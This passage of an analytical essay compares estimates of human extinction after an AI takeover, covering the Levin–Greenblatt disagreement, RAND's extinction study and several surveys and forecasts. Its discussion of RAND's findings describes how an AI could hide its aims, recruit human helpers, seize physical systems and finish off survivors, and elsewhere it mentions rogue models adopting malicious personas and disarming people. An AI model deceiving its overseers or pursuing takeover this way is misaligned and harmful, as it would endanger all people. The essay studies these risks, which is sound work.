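Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. He doesn't believe they would let AIs heat the oceans without a desperate struggle. They would either win early or give the AIs a reason to exterminate them. He also points out that defences often work until they suddenly fail. Hospitals hold down deaths in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from genocide until it loses. He compares the possible outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

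He also doubts that a rogue AI would calmly weigh human lives against distant galaxies. He says that when today's models defy people, they have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

The point about resistance is good if AIs begin to ruin the environment while people still have armies. It is less convincing once the AIs hold effectively all power, as Greenblatt assumes, because they might be able to disarm and confine people with very little effort. The airliner comparison is weaker still, because passengers are all in the same cabin, while people live on every continent and on thousands of islands. Levin and Greenblatt also disagree partly about definitions, since Levin groups a small captive population with extinction and Greenblatt doesn't.

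### How hard it is to kill every human

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, examined whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of three started from the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for AI to wipe out. They then looked for scenarios that would disprove it, considering nuclear war, disease and changes to the climate.

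The team found that extinction would be very hard to cause, but not impossible. A nuclear war would most likely leave survivors. The team could not rule out extinction through disease or deliberate damage to the climate, though either would be immensely difficult. Killing the last survivors would be a large part of the difficulty. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population.

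According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it adopted extinction as a goal, controlled the physical systems that could cause it, and persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep running as society collapsed, because the survivors would not die without further action. This last requirement resembles Cotra's idea of a self-sufficient AI population, which doesn't yet exist.

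These findings apply much better to AIs that are still planning a takeover than to AIs that have completed one, which would control the physical systems and no longer have to hide or recruit helpers. Vermeer also writes that none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident, while industrial expansion, the largest part of Greenblatt's estimate, could kill everyone without any AI intending it. These claims are compatible because RAND didn't study AIs that were rebuilding the whole surface of the planet. The RAND study is a good reason to keep the chance of extinction during a takeover low, as Greenblatt does with his 5%, but it gives little reason to lower his 15% for what might happen afterwards.

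### What surveys and forecasts measure

Greenblatt's figures apply only if a takeover happens. The overall chance of extinction also depends on how likely a takeover is, and most published probabilities combine the two questions or are about something else.

The largest survey included here is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. It appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the 2,778 AI researchers surveyed had answered in 2023. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks. Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts took part, in four stages that included discussion. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains the newest panel forecasts, collected from experts, superforecasters and members of the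 public in May and June 2026. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff used historical comparisons instead of a survey.

| Source | Date | Outcome | Estimate | Extinction separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median of 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts | Yes |
| Freitas-Groff | 2023 | Extinction by 2070; AI control of resources that people now have | 0.01–17%; 5–60% | Yes |
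| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Medians of 5% or 10%, depending on wording | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median expert: 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid | No, only mass death |

The most widely used version of the researchers' question combined two outcomes, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. If the whole 5% consisted of takeovers, it would be consistent with a 1.25% chance of extinction using Greenblatt's 25%, or almost 4% using Levin's figures, in which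 about 78% of takeovers kill everyone or nearly everyone.

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and people worried about AI might have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation didn't mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and researchers who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Who takes part can still matter a lot when people choose an event because of its subject. The audience at a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard gave a median of around 50% when asked a slightly modified version of the same question.

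Even a representative sample of AI researchers can still be guessing. Grace and colleagues warn that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting. They cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the experimenters asked the question. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of some rare events. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how AI models answered the researchers' question. The models' answer probably reflects what people have written, so it adds little independent evidence.

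Freitas-Groff's method avoids asking for opinions about AI, but it requires choosing what to compare AI with. If one treats it as a newly dominant species, the arrival of humans is an alarming precedent, because many large animals died out soon afterwards. If one treats it as another alleged threat to humanity, like an asteroid or a supernova, the risk looks tiny. A further comparison is with dangerous inventions. Starting from a standard assumption about unknown frequencies, a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, $n$ dangerous inventions without an extinction imply a chance of

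$$\frac{0.5}{n+1}$$

that the next one causes extinction. This is about 4.5% after 10 inventions and 0.6% after 80, so the answer depends on what counts as a dangerous invention.

These figures date from 2023 and predate most of the evidence about how AI agents behave, but they are still useful for comparing outcomes. Freitas-Groff found that AI control of resources was much more likely than extinction. Such control is a broader category than takeover, because it could be lawful and might even benefit people.

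The 2026 panel is useful because it is recent and separates slow from rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. The median expert gives that scenario a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. With slow progress, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%. But a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave over seven billion people alive, and human misuse of AI could cause it without any takeover. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses an even lower threshold. Its experts judged the chance of harms by 2030 that could include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so their answers are almost no evidence about extinction.

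Individual estimates vary even more, partly because people mean different things by "doom". Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently put the chance of doom at 10–20%, but said that anybody who offers such a number "is really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that these numbers sound scientific but aren't based on data.

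In September 2026, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. If extinction could come only through a takeover, and Greenblatt is right that a quarter of takeovers would cause it, the chance of a takeover in that decade would have to be above 40%. With Levin's figures, it would have to be above about 13%.
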